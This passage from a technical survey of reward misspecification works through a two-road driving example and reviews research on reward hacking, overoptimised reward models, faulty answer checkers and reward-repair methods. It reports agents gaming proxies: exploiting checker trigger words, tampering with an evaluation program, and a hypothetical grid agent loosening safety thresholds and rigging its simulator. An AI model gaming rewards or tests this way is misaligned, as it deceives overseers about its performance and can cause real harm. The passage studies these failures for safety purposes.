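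An inferred limit can also carry over to a new environment. In this example, if the only feature is whether a journey ends in a crash, the demonstrations show that a crash probability of 3.8 per cent is acceptable. At $q=0.1$, the agent could take the fast road on at most about 6 per cent of journeys. In a driving simulation, CoCoRL learned safe behaviour that transferred to new tasks, while methods based on inverse reinforcement learning often produced unsafe policies.

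CoCoRL requires the relevant features as input, and the demonstrated policies must be safe. It doesn't require the drivers' rewards, and its safety guarantee doesn't depend on their driving optimally. But safety here refers to average cost, which a few journeys may not show. Suppose a reckless driver always takes the fast road at $q=0.01$ and contributes five journeys. With probability 0.6, none of them includes a crash, and the agent would then treat always driving fast as safe.

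## What follows when the reward function is wrong

An agent given a written reward doesn't have to infer what people want, but the reward can still be wrong. Suppose the designers of the two roads write the usual rewards of 0.8, 1 and 0, but leave out the loss of 20 they actually suffer each time the agent enters Crash.

### A true theorem about the wrong function

Let $F(q)$ be the expected number of paid steps on a fast journey, which is also the journey's value under the written reward. Each paid step carries a probability $q$ of entering Crash, so a fast journey crashes with probability $qF(q)$. Its intended value is therefore

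$$F(q)-20\,qF(q)=(1-20q)\,F(q).$$

| Value per journey at $q=0.01$ | Written reward | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|
| Slow road | 8 | 8 |
| Fast road | 9.56 | 7.65 |

The written reward favours the fast road by 1.56, and the intended reward favours the slow road by 0.35.

Regret theorems still hold here for the written reward. Suppose the agent takes the slow road in $N$ of its first $K$ episodes. Its regret is $1.56N$ under the written reward and $0.35(K-N)$ under the intended one. Under a no-regret guarantee, $N/K$ shrinks to zero, so the intended regret per episode approaches 0.35, and does so faster with a better algorithm. An agent that drives fast in all of its first 1,000 episodes has no regret under the written reward and about 350 under the intended one.

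Under the written reward, the fast road is better whenever $q$ is below 0.0507, but under the intended reward it is better only when $q$ is below about 0.0085. Between these values, an agent that maximises the written reward takes the wrong road even if it has learned $q$ exactly. Just below 0.0507, it loses about 8.1 in intended reward per journey.

Better information can do harm. A pessimistic agent with no information about $q$ takes the slow road, which is the right choice at $q=0.01$. A record of 58 fast steps without a crash then lets it conclude with 95 per cent confidence that $q$ is below 0.0507, so it switches to the fast road. The designers lose 0.35 per journey as a result, even though the record is accurate and the inference is sound.

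### Small errors on average

At $q=0.01$, the omitted penalty makes the written reward too high by an expected 0.2 on each fast step, and the written reward is correct everywhere else. The earlier bound of $2eH$, which applies when every reward is within $e$ of the truth, is 4 with $e=0.2$. The actual loss of 0.35 is well below this bound.

A developer who tests a learned reward on recorded journeys normally measures its average error, not its largest. Suppose a learned reward has the same flaw, and 1 per cent of the recorded journeys take the fast road. A fast journey has 9.56 rewarded steps out of 10, each off by 0.2, so the average error over all recorded steps is about 0.002. If 0.002 were the largest error anywhere, the agent could lose at most 0.04 per journey. But an agent that maximises this reward takes the fast road every time, not once in 100 journeys, so its average error is 100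 times the recorded one, which is enough to reverse the choice.

In general, let $D(s,a)$ be the share of recorded steps that fall on a state-action pair, $d^\pi(s,a)$ the share under policy $\pi$, and $\delta(s,a)$ the error in the reward. Then

$$\sum_{s,a}d^\pi(s,a)\,|\delta(s,a)|\ \le\ \max_{s,a}\frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{D(s,a)}\ \sum_{s,a}D(s,a)\,|\delta(s,a)|.$$

The ratio on the right measures how badly the record covers the policy. It is about 1.01 for the slow road and 100 for the fast one.

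Whether a low average error is reassuring depends on which the developer fixes first, the record or the error. If the record is fixed first and covers every state and action, a low enough error guarantees a good choice. To reverse the choice at $q=0.01$, the errors must shift the comparison between the roads by 0.35 per journey, or 0.035 per step. This shift adds least to the average error when it falls on the road that appears least often in the record. With 1 per cent of journeys on the fast road, any average error below 0.00035 rules out a reversal. With half the journeys on each road, an error below 0.0175 is enough.

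If the developer sets the error limit first, however, some record of journeys will satisfy it and still lead to the wrong road. For a limit of 0.0001, this happens if only one recorded journey in 2,000 is fast.

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) state the general conclusion in the title of their paper, *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions: Low Training Error Does Not Guarantee Low Regret*. They measure normalised regret, which Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, describe as the shortfall from the best possible value, divided by the gap between the best and worst possible values. Normalised regret depends heavily on how bad the worst policy is. If the two roads are the only options, the fast road at $q=0.01$ has a normalised regret of 1, the maximum, because it is the worst policy. If the car could also hit a wall before its first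 step, for a return of −20, the fast road would have a normalised regret of about 0.01.

### Proxies that can never mislead

Designers could accept an inaccurate reward if they knew that increasing it would never reduce the intended one. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turn this into a definition. Two reward functions are hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

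$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi'),$$

where $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the expected returns under the two functions. Otherwise they are unhackable. One function may treat two policies as equal where the other doesn't, as long as they never rank a pair in opposite orders.

A proxy can omit part of the true reward and still be unhackable. In an example from the paper, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values each clean room at 1. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom but nothing for the kitchen is unhackable. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. Rounding can also make a proxy hackable, depending on the true values. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives 1 per room is unhackable. If the kitchen is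 worth 3, the same proxy is hackable, because the kitchen alone is then worth more than the other two rooms together.

The cleaning robot follows one of eight fixed plans, but the test is much harder to pass when policies can be random. Suppose a crash costs 10 instead of 20, and the car may also stay parked for a return of 0. At $q=0.01$, the parked car, the slow road and the fast road are worth 0, 8 and 9.56 under the written reward, and 0, 8 and 8.61 under the intended one, so both functions rank the three in the same order. But a policy that takes the fast road with probability 0.9 and otherwise stays parked is worth 8.61 under the written reward, which is more than the slow road, and 7.75 under the intended reward, which is less, so the pair is hackable.

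This happens because the expected return is linear in how often a policy visits each state-action pair:

$$J(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}r(s,a)\,n_\pi(s,a),$$

where $n_\pi(s,a)$ is the expected number of visits, discounted if the returns are. One can picture each reward function as an arrow in the space of visit counts, pointing in the direction in which the return rises fastest. Unless two arrows point the same way, some change in the visit counts raises one return and lowers the other. If the agent can vary its policy slightly in every direction, it can make that change.

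Skalse, Howe and colleagues prove that, over all stochastic policies, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. This holds for any transition probabilities. It also holds if we consider only near-optimal policies or only nearly deterministic ones, since both sets still allow small variations in every direction.

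When the set of policies is finite, however, such as the set of all deterministic policies, the paper proves that every reward function has another that is unhackable with it and is neither constant nor equivalent to it. The proof gradually changes the reward until some policies tie, just before their order would reverse. In the two-road example without random choices, raising the crash penalty from 0 does this. At $q=0.01$, the slow and fast roads tie at a penalty of 16.3. Designers who omit a penalty no larger than that have an unhackable proxy, but those who omit a penalty of 20 don't. The theorem shows only that an unhackable proxy exists, so the one the designers wrote may still be hackable.

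The definition is strict, as the paper that proposes it acknowledges. When the penalty for a crash is 10, the fast road is best under both functions, so an agent that finds the best policy for the written reward does no harm, even though the pair is hackable. The definition also counts harmless disagreements. An agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to find a policy that solves climate change, but such a policy would make the dishwashing reward hackable. Hackability means only that some change in policy would raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward, and training may never make that change.

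Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) call this definition too restrictive in *Correlated Proxies*. In their alternative, the designers choose a reference policy, and the proxy must be correlated with the intended reward under that policy. This requirement excludes functions that nobody would have considered a reasonable proxy. A proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less intended reward than the reference policy does. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates their definition.

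Suppose that $q=0.01$, a crash again carries a penalty of 20, and the reference policy is a driver who takes the fast road on 1 per cent of journeys. If we subtract the expected crash penalty at each fast step, the written and intended rewards have a correlation of about 0.65 over this driver's steps. Under the intended reward, the driver averages almost 8 per journey and the policy that maximises the written reward averages 7.65, so the written reward is hackable. With a crash penalty of 10, it isn't hackable relative to any reference policy, because the same policy is best under both functions.

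### Corrupted observations

The agent may also observe false values of a correct reward. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) gives each state a true reward and a corruption function that turns it into the reward the agent observes. In one example, a household robot short-circuits its reward sensor by standing in the shower, and the sensor then reports the maximum reward. Because this error is systematic, averaging more observations does not remove it. The paper measures regret in true reward, so a robot that stays in the shower has high regret.

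If any true reward function and any corruption are possible, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent. The proof pairs each world with another in which the true reward is $1-r$ instead of $r$, but corruption makes the observed rewards the same. The agent therefore behaves identically in both worlds, and its true rewards in the two add up to 1 per step.

Suppose the agent on the two roads observes the usual rewards of 0.8, 1 and 0. These are the true rewards in one world, but in the mirror world the true rewards are 0.2, 0 and 1, so at $q=0.01$ the slow road is worth 2 and the fast road 0.44. An agent that always takes the same road loses 1.56 per journey in one of the two worlds. An agent that tosses a coin loses 0.78 on average in each, and no agent can guarantee a smaller average loss.

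Designers can rule out some kinds of corruption, for instance by guaranteeing that the reward is accurate in the laboratory and that only a limited number of other states are corrupt. But Everitt and colleagues show that a Bayesian agent, which weighs the possible worlds by their probability, can still have nearly the maximum regret, even if high rewards are plentiful and the agent can reach every state and stay there. They also consider assuming that the observed reward is always within a small distance of the true one. The uniform error bound would then apply, but all of their examples violate this assumption.

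"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" treats a badly written reward as one kind of corruption. Its first example is an agent in a boat-racing game that circled a lagoon, hitting the same targets for points, and lost every race. The same mathematics applies to a badly written reward as to other kinds of corruption, because in each case one function determines the reward the agent observes and another determines how well it has done.

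A faulty reward sensor and a wrong reward formula need different fixes. An agent that knows the correct formula and can observe its state can calculate the reward without the sensor. But if the formula omits the penalty for a crash, the calculated reward will omit it too. Engineers can also detect a faulty sensor by comparing it with a second one, but comparing the formula with a copy of itself won't reveal an error because the two will always agree.

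### How competence can lead to catastrophe

The agent can do only limited damage on the two roads. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) considers agents with far more options. It argues that if such an agent is capable enough, almost any fixed reward for outcomes leads to catastrophe unless the designers put a prohibitive amount of information into the reward. The paper calls these rewards consequentialist because they depend on what happens and not on which actions caused it.

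In this model, an outcome may be a whole course of events, and the intended reward $r^\star$ gives each outcome a number between −1 and 1. The designers write a proxy reward $\hat r$ without knowing which environment the agent will face. The agent knows the environment and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

A result is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold $V^\dagger$ that lies between two reference values. The contemporary value $V_0$ is the best expected result of a policy chosen without any information about the environment or the intended reward. For instance, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network will probably fall over, which is useless but harmless. The primordial value $\bar V$ is the best expected result if a capable agent maximises a reward function chosen without such information. A superintelligent robot with a random objective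 might rearrange the world into something nobody wants. The paper assumes that, in complex environments, $\bar V$ is close to zero and $V_0$ is well above it.

The main theorem gives the minimum amount of information that the proxy must contain about the intended reward if the expected result is to reach the threshold:

$$I(r^\star;\hat r)\ \ge\ \frac{1}{p_{\text{att}}}\ d_{\text{KL}}\Big(\text{Bern}(V^\dagger)\ \Big\|\ \text{Bern}\big(\bar V+\tfrac{\bar\sigma}{2}\big)\Big).$$

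The left side is the mutual information in bits. On the right, $\bar\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the result of maximising an uninformed reward. $\text{Bern}(p)$ is a coin that lands heads with probability $p$, and $d_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much two coins differ. This divergence increases as safe outcomes become rarer. Each outcome has a probability with which a capable agent could bring it about, averaged over the possible environments, and $p_{\text{att}}$ is the largest of these averages.

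A simple case shows why attainability matters. Suppose the possible outcomes fall at random into 1,000 groups, and only one group will be attainable. The designers don't know which, so $p_{\text{att}}$ is 0.001. The agent will choose the outcome in that group with the highest proxy reward, so the proxy must rank a safe outcome first in most groups. If the rewards of different outcomes are independent, information about one group doesn't help with the others, and the designers must supply information for each. With $V^\dagger=0.5$ and $\bar V+\bar\sigma/2=0.001$, this takes at least 4 bits per group, or 4,000 bits in total.

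Whether the total is prohibitive depends on the numbers. If $p_{\text{att}}$ is one in a billion, the same calculation gives 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte, which designers could conceivably provide. Marklund and colleagues suggest that, for an agent that maintains software, specifying one outcome might take terabytes and the designers might need to specify millions or billions of outcomes. But the bound includes only the information needed to pick out some safe outcome, which can be much less than a full description requires. If one outcome in a million were safe, about 20 bits would be enough to identify a safe one.

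The result depends on the agent's competence. The paper's main example is a coding agent for an electricity grid, whose reward depends on the number of outages and on whether its code passes simulation tests. An incompetent agent would struggle to get any change accepted. A very competent one might loosen the sensor thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, which reduces the outage count, and then alter the simulator so that the tests still pass. This could cause a catastrophic blackout. The designers could change the reward to exclude this plan once they had thought of it, but there may be too many such plans to list in advance.

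Another theorem in the paper, Goldilocks' Law, shows that a moderate amount of optimisation can be useful. The agent begins by choosing at random among the best uninformed policies, then shifts probability towards policies with a higher proxy reward, with the strength of the shift set by a number $\lambda$. If the uninformed policies sometimes differ in intended value, some proxy and some $\lambda$ give a better result than $V_0$, however few bits the designers may convey. The proof uses a proxy equal to the intended reward plus random noise. A small shift towards such a proxy helps on average because its errors favour good and bad policies equally.

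The two roads show a similar pattern if the penalty for a crash is 100. At $q=0.01$, the fast road has an intended value of 0, the same as parking. Suppose the agent starts with equal probabilities of parking, driving slowly and driving fast. It then multiplies each probability by $e^{\lambda J}$, where $J$ is that option's value under the written reward, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

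| $\lambda$ | Probability of the fast road | Average intended value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 2.67 |
| 0.17 | 0.51 | 3.12 |
| 1 | 0.83 | 1.39 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 0 |

At first the agent mainly stops parking, which is an improvement. Then it mainly replaces slow journeys with fast ones. The best $\lambda$ depends on the intended reward, so designers who forgot the penalty for a crash can't calculate it, and the theorem gives no method for finding it.

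### A scale for catastrophe

The threshold $V^\dagger$ depends on the primordial value, and therefore on what an agent with an unrelated objective would do. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* describes as "problematic" a definition of this kind that the same researchers had used in an early version of the other paper. Its validity rests on facts about the environment that aren't obvious. This doesn't affect the proof of the information bound, but it makes it less certain that every result below $V^\dagger$ should count as a catastrophe.

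Their new definition uses two other reference values. Baseline value $V^\emptyset$ is the expected return if nobody deploys the agent. Orthogonal value $V^\perp$ is the expected return of a random course of events that is independent of the intended reward and has the simplest distribution, meaning the one that the shortest computer program can describe. Performance $V$ is $\eta$-catastrophic, for $\eta$ between 0 and 1, if

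$$V\le\eta V^\perp+(1-\eta)V^\emptyset.$$

The agent does no better at $\eta=0$ than if nobody had deployed it, and at $\eta=1$ it has eliminated the existing world's entire advantage over an arbitrary one.

A worked example uses a 48-by-48 grid with one square that people seek and another that they avoid. People have already moved close to the good square and would continue to approach it without the agent. The baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the favourable starting position and 3.7 from further progress. The orthogonal value is 0, because a path unrelated to people's preferences is as likely to pass near the bad square as the good one. An agent with an expected return of 3.9 or less is therefore 0.5-catastrophic.

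A more intuitive example is a city that players have built in the computer game Minecraft. A uniformly random arrangement of blocks would contain no buildings or parks, but it would also be very unlikely to contain the worst possible city, such as one full of giant spiders for somebody who fears them. The researchers prefer orthogonal value to worst-case value because they want to measure the damage from an agent that is indifferent to people's wishes, not one that is malicious. The paper defines catastrophe but doesn't prove that misspecified rewards cause it.

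Whether the same agent counts as harmful or beneficial can depend on the baseline. If people would otherwise drive the slow road themselves, the baseline is 8, and an agent that earns 7.65 does harm. Using 0 in place of the orthogonal value, the agent is 0.04-catastrophic. If the car would otherwise stay parked, the baseline is 0 and the same agent is beneficial, although its regret is still 0.35 per journey.

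### Whether the assumptions fit a narrow task

The information bound requires that the rewards of different outcomes be independent, that the intended reward be independent of what is attainable, and that the designers fix the proxy in advance. These assumptions are a poor fit for a narrow engineering task.

If one outcome is always attainable, $p_{\text{att}}$ is 1 and the designers need no list of alternatives. The slow road always allows a safe journey, so the bound in the numerical example would fall from 4,000 bits to 4. In a second theorem, Marklund and colleagues allow for generalisation by grouping outcomes with identical rewards, and $p_{\text{att}}$ then refers to the most attainable group. A drone may have almost no chance of following one exact flight path, but if it can stay within a metre of its target on nine days out of ten, the factor $1/p_{\text{att}}$ is only 1.1. They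 argue that grouping may not help, because all the outcomes in a group may be attainable in the same environments. But in a task like the drone's, one flight path in the group is usually available when another isn't.

The drone's rewards aren't independent either, since heights of 10 and 10.1 metres are almost equally good. A formula with a few numbers can therefore rank every height. Engineers also choose targets that they expect the machine to reach, so the intended reward depends on what is attainable. Human preferences in general may depend on it too. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* mentions that people need oxygen and live on a planet that has it, because they evolved there. Finally, the theorem applies to a fixed objective, whereas reward designers commonly revise their functions after watching the agent.

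The written reward can still be wrong when the bound is low. Four bits may be necessary on the two roads, but designers can supply many more and still leave out the penalty for a crash. Skalse, Howe and colleagues add that a reward for a narrow task will be hackable relative to people's broader values if the agent can follow any stochastic policy. The harm this allows depends on which outcomes the agent can reach. The grid operator's reward would look narrow because it has only two parts, outages and test results. But an agent that can rewrite both the safety thresholds and the simulator can reach outcomes that its designers never considered when they wrote the reward.

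## Measured failures of written rewards and ways to correct them

In most real tasks, nobody has written down the intended reward. To measure the harm from a proxy, researchers therefore choose both the proxy and the intended reward, and withhold the intended reward from the agent.

### Simulated tasks with two rewards

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on nine proxy rewards in four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting social-distancing rules in a pandemic, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and playing the Atari game Riverraid. Some proxies gave the right goals the wrong weights, and others replaced a goal with a related quantity or measured it over too small an area.

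For five of the nine proxies, agents with larger neural networks earned less intended reward. In four of these, the reward fell suddenly because the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour above a certain network size. In one traffic task, the agent controls a car that has to join a motorway. The intended reward depends on commuting time, but the proxy measures average speed. Agents with small networks joined the motorway and slowed the other cars slightly, while those with larger networks stopped the car on the slip road. Suppose ten cars are travelling at 30 metres per second, and letting one more join would slow all eleven to 25. If that car stays stopped on the slip road, the average speed of all eleven is 27.3, so stopping earns a higher proxy reward even though the car's passenger never arrives.

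Besides network size, longer training eventually reduced the intended reward in Riverraid, and finer control of the car's acceleration reduced it in a traffic task. The written and intended rewards were positively correlated in most cases, even for agents that exploited the difference between them, so checking their correlation would have given little warning.

Pan and colleagues also tested detectors that compare an agent's actions with those of a trusted policy. A good detector should give a harmful policy a higher anomaly score than an acceptable one. The detectors did so for 45 to 89 per cent of pairs of harmful and acceptable policies, depending on the task and the detector. Guessing would give 50 per cent. Every detector scored below 60 per cent on at least one task.

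The researchers designed the proxies to be wrong, so five out of nine isn't an estimate of how often real rewards fail. The experiments show that a more capable agent trained on the same proxy can do worse on the true reward, and that results from smaller agents may not predict when this will happen.

### Learned rewards under increasing optimisation

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured the same effect for rewards learned from comparisons. The researchers replaced human raters with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold reward model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring one as preferred. The researchers trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of these labels, optimised a language model against one of the smaller models, and scored the results with the gold model.

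They used two methods of optimisation. One was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-$n$ sampling, generates $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. They measured how far each method moved the language model from its starting point by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For best-of-$n$ this is $\ln n-(n-1)/n$, or 5.9 at $n=1{,}000$. With $d$ as the square root of the divergence, the gold score followed

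$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad\text{and}\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(\alpha'-\beta'\ln d).$$

The constants depend on the reward model's size and training data. The gain from best-of-$n$ peaks at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$ and disappears at twice that distance, which is four times the divergence at the peak. With reinforcement learning, the gain disappears at $e$ times the peak distance, or 7.4 times the divergence at the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted results up to 60,000.

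This fall in the gold score suggests that the proxy's errors are larger for the unusual responses that optimisation finds. Random noise alone would not produce it. If the proxy equalled the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as the gold reward, the gold score would rise on average by half as much as the proxy and would never decline.

More comparisons and larger reward models improved results, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation but peaked at nearly the same divergence. This differs from Pan and colleagues' finding that larger agents exploited their proxies more, although Gao and colleagues compared only two language model sizes.

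*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) finds that performance grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M,K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the permitted divergence. The smaller of $\log M$ and $K$ therefore limits performance. If one ignores constants and uses natural logarithms, performance with 100,000 comparisons stops improving once the permitted divergence exceeds about 11.5, and doubling the number of comparisons raises that threshold by only 0.7. The formula explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in experiments with a gold model of 70 billion parameters. In both papers a model replaces human raters, so the results don't include errors in the raters' judgement.

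### Programs that check answers

For mathematics and code, developers often replace the learned reward with a program that checks responses, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The language model writes several responses to each prompt, and the program scores each one 1 or 0, for example by comparing the final answer with an answer key or running the code against tests. Training then raises the probability of responses that score above the average for that prompt.

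Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, survey 58 studies of the errors that answer checkers make. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) compares a rule-based checker with a language-model judge on 500 mathematics problems. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrites correct answers in equivalent forms and counts how many of the rewritten answers each of four checkers accepts.

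| Checker | Error | Frequency | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based, mathematics | Rejects a correct answer | 10.4% of items | *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* |
| Rule-based, mathematics | Accepts a wrong answer | None in 500 items | Same |
| Language-model judge, mathematics | Rejects a correct answer | 16.2% of items | Same |
| Language-model judge, mathematics | Accepts a wrong answer | 33.6% of items | Same |
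| Four mathematics checkers | Fail to accept an equivalent answer | 4.8% to 46.2% of rewrites | Xin |
| Tests in MBPP, a set of programming problems | Accept code that stricter tests reject | 15.3% of samples | Gupta and Joshi |
| Tests in SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs | Accept a known wrong repair that an attacker found | 28.5% of sampled tasks | Gupta and Joshi |
| Scripts that grade agents' use of tools | The agent exploits the grader | 0% to 22.3% across 13 frontier models | Gupta and Joshi |

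The frequencies measure different things because the figure for software repairs comes from a deliberate search for weaknesses, while the one for MBPP comes from a model's ordinary output. Inspection showed that only about half of the suspect MBPP programs were wrong.

Checkers reject many correct answers for trivial reasons. In one case, the key gives a probability as 448/15625, and the checker rejects 0.028672, which is the same number. Xin found that spaces and punctuation caused 93 per cent of one checker's failures, so adding a full stop to a correct answer could get it marked wrong. Another checker allowed a relative error of 0.01 per cent, so it rejected answers that were off by one when the true answer was below 10,000 but wrongly accepted them when it was 10,000 or more.

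### Errors a model can learn to trigger

Suppose a checker accepts a wrong response with probability $a$ and rejects a correct one with probability $b$, regardless of what else the response contains. A wrong response then earns $a$ on average and a correct one $1-b$, so being correct is worth

$$J=1-a-b.$$

As long as $J$ is positive, correct responses have a higher expected reward than incorrect ones, and random errors mainly slow learning. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, reversing the rewards on 40 per cent of questions reduced $J$ to 0.2. A Qwen model still improved from 5 to 72 per cent on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 76 per cent without the errors. With half the rewards reversed, $J$ was zero and the model learned nothing. However, a positive $J$ does not guarantee learning, because a Llama model collapsed when 30 per cent of rewards were reversed, although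 $J$ was 0.4.

The results are very different when an error depends on something the model can put in its response. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) studies such errors in controlled experiments, whose figures Gupta and Joshi report. On arithmetic tasks, a model trained with a correct checker answered 85.6 per cent of questions correctly at the first attempt. When the checker also accepted any response containing the word "python", accuracy fell to 0.6 per cent. When it accepted any response opening with "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3 per cent. The damage depended on how often the model used the trigger word before training and how much more reward the trigger brought. The model didn't exploit a trigger that worked only half the time, because the extra reward was too small.

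By this reasoning, the checker that accepts answers off by one may do little harm. The error is completely predictable, but a model can exploit it only if its answer is already within 0.01 per cent of the correct one. Xin ran no training experiments to test this guess.

Models have also found triggers that nobody planted. Gupta and Joshi report a run with a language-model judge in which 94 per cent of responses turned into the phrase "Thought Process:". With another judge, five of ten runs collapsed, mostly into empty responses. When models could overwrite the program that evaluated them, one eventually tampered with it in 99.9 per cent of attempts and solved 1.2 per cent of the problems. By contrast, training with the weak MBPP tests raised the training reward but did not change accuracy on new problems.

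Testing a checker on existing responses can miss errors, because they may be concentrated in the responses that the trained policy will produce. Testing a learned reward on recorded journeys has the same weakness. For example, one judge without an answer key rejected 68 per cent of a weaker model's wrong answers, but only 17 per cent of a stronger model's.

Benchmark scores can rise even when the reward is wrong. Random rewards improved one Qwen model's mathematics score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Researchers disagree about the reason, and one explanation is that the model had already seen the benchmark's problems. Gupta and Joshi note that 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family, so it is unclear how far the results apply to other models.

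### Repairing the checker

If developers know $a$ and $b$, they can replace the observed reward $\tilde r$ with $(\tilde r-a)/J$, which averages 1 for correct responses and 0 for wrong ones. The correction amplifies noise when $J$ is small, and it requires the errors to be independent of the content of the response. Gupta and Joshi found no test of the correction against errors that a model could learn to trigger. A related correction failed when the answer key contained the model's own typical mistakes, even though the researchers supplied the true error rates.

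Developers can also add a model-based checker to a rule-based one, which *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) recommends when the rules reject too many correct answers. Model-based checkers are more accurate than rule-based ones on fixed sets of responses but easier to exploit during training. In the paper's experiments, checkers that classify a response directly resisted exploitation better than those that write out a judgement. Gupta and Joshi report that combining rules with a model raised accuracy by 2.3 points and increased training time by about a quarter.

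Another approach is to find the triggers and train the judge to reject them. In one set of experiments, this reduced the average number of wrongly accepted responses per run from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses. But a new search found other triggers that fooled the retrained judges between 9 and 31 per cent of the time. Developers need a person or system that can recognise wrong answers the judge misses. In the "python" experiments, using a perfect checker at every second training step prevented collapse, but the model kept producing the trigger.

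### Treating the written reward as evidence

Inverse reward design, the proposal by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, turns the written reward $\hat r$ into evidence by means of a probability model. If $\pi_{\hat r}$ is the best policy for $\hat r$ in the environment the designers had in mind and $J_r$ is the return under a possible intended reward $r$, the agent uses the model

$$P(\hat r\mid r)\propto e^{\beta J_r(\pi_{\hat r})},$$

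where a larger $\beta$ means more careful designers. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each intended reward.

Suppose the designers in the two-road example imagined a fast road with $q=0$ and wrote the usual rewards with no penalty for a crash. The agent starts out considering penalties of 0, 20 and 100 equally likely. Nobody would crash in the designers' environment, so the written reward would have worked equally well for all three penalties, and the agent learns nothing about which is right. If the agent is then on a road with $q=0.01$, the fast road is worth 9.56, 7.65 or 0 under the three penalties, which averages 5.74. The slow road is worth 8 in every case, so the agent takes it, whereas an agent that took the written reward literally would drive fast.

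The agent needs to know which environment the designers considered. If it assumes they considered $q=0.01$, it will infer that a penalty of 20 is unlikely, because careful designers who intended that penalty would have seen that the written reward loses 0.35 per journey. With $\beta=10$ and only two candidate functions, one for each road, such designers would have about a 3 per cent chance of choosing the function that favours the fast road. If the designers overlooked the problem, the agent becomes confident in the wrong reward. The agent also needs a list of possible intended rewards that includes the right one, and the road it chooses depends on the initial probabilities of those rewards. If a penalty of 0 starts with a probability of 90 per cent and the others with 5 per cent each, the fast road is worth 8.99 on average, and the agent takes it.

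The evidence Pan and colleagues cite comes from a 10-by-10 navigation grid, where the method reduced the harm from an incorrect sensor reading that appeared only at test time. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* points out that the method requires the written reward to produce nearly optimal behaviour in the settings its designers wrote it for, and that the paper's own tasks don't meet this requirement.

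### Correcting a reward from preferences

The alternative in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* is to keep the written reward and learn a correction $g$:

$$r(s,a,s')=\hat r(s,a,s')+g(s,a,s').$$

The algorithm, PBRR, trains a policy on the current reward. People then compare that policy's trajectories with those of a reference policy, and the algorithm updates $g$ and repeats. These comparisons alone don't determine where $g$ should change the reward, so PBRR adds two terms to the usual Bradley-Terry loss. If the written reward already ranks a pair correctly, the first term pushes $g$ toward zero on both trajectories. If the ranking is wrong, the second favors lowering the reward of the rejected trajectory over raising that of the chosen one. Both terms weaken over time because the assumptions behind them may be wrong.

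Suppose the reference policy takes the slow road and the designers have left out a crash penalty of 20. A fast journey without a crash scores 10, and people prefer it to a slow one, so PBRR does not change the rewards for ordinary fast and slow steps. A fast journey that crashes after nine rewarded steps scores 9 under the written reward, but people prefer the slow journey, which scores 8. PBRR therefore lowers the reward of the crashed journey, mostly at the transition into Crash, because it is designed to limit changes to ordinary fast steps. At $q=0.01$, only about one fast journey in ten contains that transition, so people have to compare enough journeys to include some crashes.

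The paper proves a regret bound for a version of PBRR that sometimes explores other pairs of policies. With known transitions, after $T$ rounds of comparisons the regret is at most of order

$$C_1\left(\kappa\sqrt{\lambda}\,W+\kappa\sqrt m+BW\sqrt m\right)\sqrt{Tm},$$

up to logarithms. Here $m$ is the number of features that describe a trajectory, $B$ and $W$ are known limits on the lengths of the feature and weight vectors, and $\lambda$ controls the regularisation. $C_1$, which is at least 1, sets how readily the algorithm settles for comparisons with the reference policy, and $\kappa$ is the inverse of the smallest slope of the Bradley-Terry curve. The theorem assumes that the intended return is a weighted sum of known features and that people answer according to the Bradley-Terry model. If the transitions are unknown, the bound gains further terms but still grows as $\sqrt T$.

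The guarantee can take a long time to become useful. If journeys differ by up to 10 in total reward, $\kappa$ is about 22,000. With three features and $C_1=1$, the term $\kappa m\sqrt T$ alone exceeds $10T$, the most an agent could lose, for about the first 44 million rounds.

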